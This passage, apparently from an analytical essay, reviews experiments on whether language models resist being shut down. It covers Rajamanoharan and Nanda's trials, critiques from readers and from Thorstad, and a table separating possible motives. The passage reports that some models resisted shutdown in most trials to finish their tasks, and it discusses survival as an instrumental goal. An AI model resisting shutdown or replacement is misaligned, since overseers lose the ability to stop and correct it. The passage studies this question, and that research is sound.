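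The researchers then told Gemini that a newer model would permanently replace it, and it still complied every time. o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, in 500 trials each. All three models did the same when the shutdown came after they had finished the task. Gemini had no failures in 1,000 trials, so its true failure rate in these conditions is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to finish their task and were unsure which instruction mattered more. In some of the trials where Gemini didn't comply, its written reasoning also included speculation about whether the shutdown was part of the puzzle. The researchers don't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but think this test is too sensitive to its wording to measure one.

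Some readers of their post replied that they were worried about the model avoiding shutdown to finish its task. Such a model is treating survival as an instrumental goal, and clearer instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. One response distinguished a model that avoids shutdown for its current task from one that has learned to preserve itself in general. The test is at most good evidence of the first, and even the second might treat survival as a means to its other goals.

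Thorstad asks whether the results support fears that a future AI system would resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe. He accepts that some models resist in some situations, but gives reasons not to infer much more: the task involved no serious harm, the results came from one study of one task, most of the remaining resistance came from one model, and clearer instructions could remove the behaviour.

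The point about a single task is good, because more trials of one task don't show what happens in others. The one about a single model is weaker. Three models resisted in most trials without an instruction, and the Grok 4 results he contrasts with the others come from instructions in the user's message, where models were more likely to obey.

### Why these tests don't isolate a terminal preference

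At least three motives could produce the same resistance. A model might value running for its own sake, it might want to finish its task, or it might misread what the user wants. The tests vary the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, and the motives lead to different predictions in some of these conditions:

| Condition | Terminal preference for running | Pursuit of the task | Misread instructions |
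|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | Resists | Resists | May resist |
| Shutdown clearly takes priority | Resists if the preference outweighs obedience | Resists if the task outweighs obedience | Complies |
| The task is already finished | Resists if the preference outweighs obedience | Complies | Complies |

The condition with a finished task is the most informative, and all three models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested complied. This counts against a strong terminal preference for running in those models. But a model with a weaker preference would also comply if it cared more about following instructions, just as a planner that values running will stop for a large enough reward. A model might also comply because it doesn't believe the shutdown is real.

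The tests also do not show whether a model pursues its task because finishing has become a goal in its own right or because it still predicts a reward that is no longer given. Suppose training rewarded a model for finishing tasks and never for leaving them undone. In a test with fixed weights and no reward, the model might keep finishing tasks for either reason. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change the reward for finishing, let the model keep learning, and see whether its resistance to shutdown faded.
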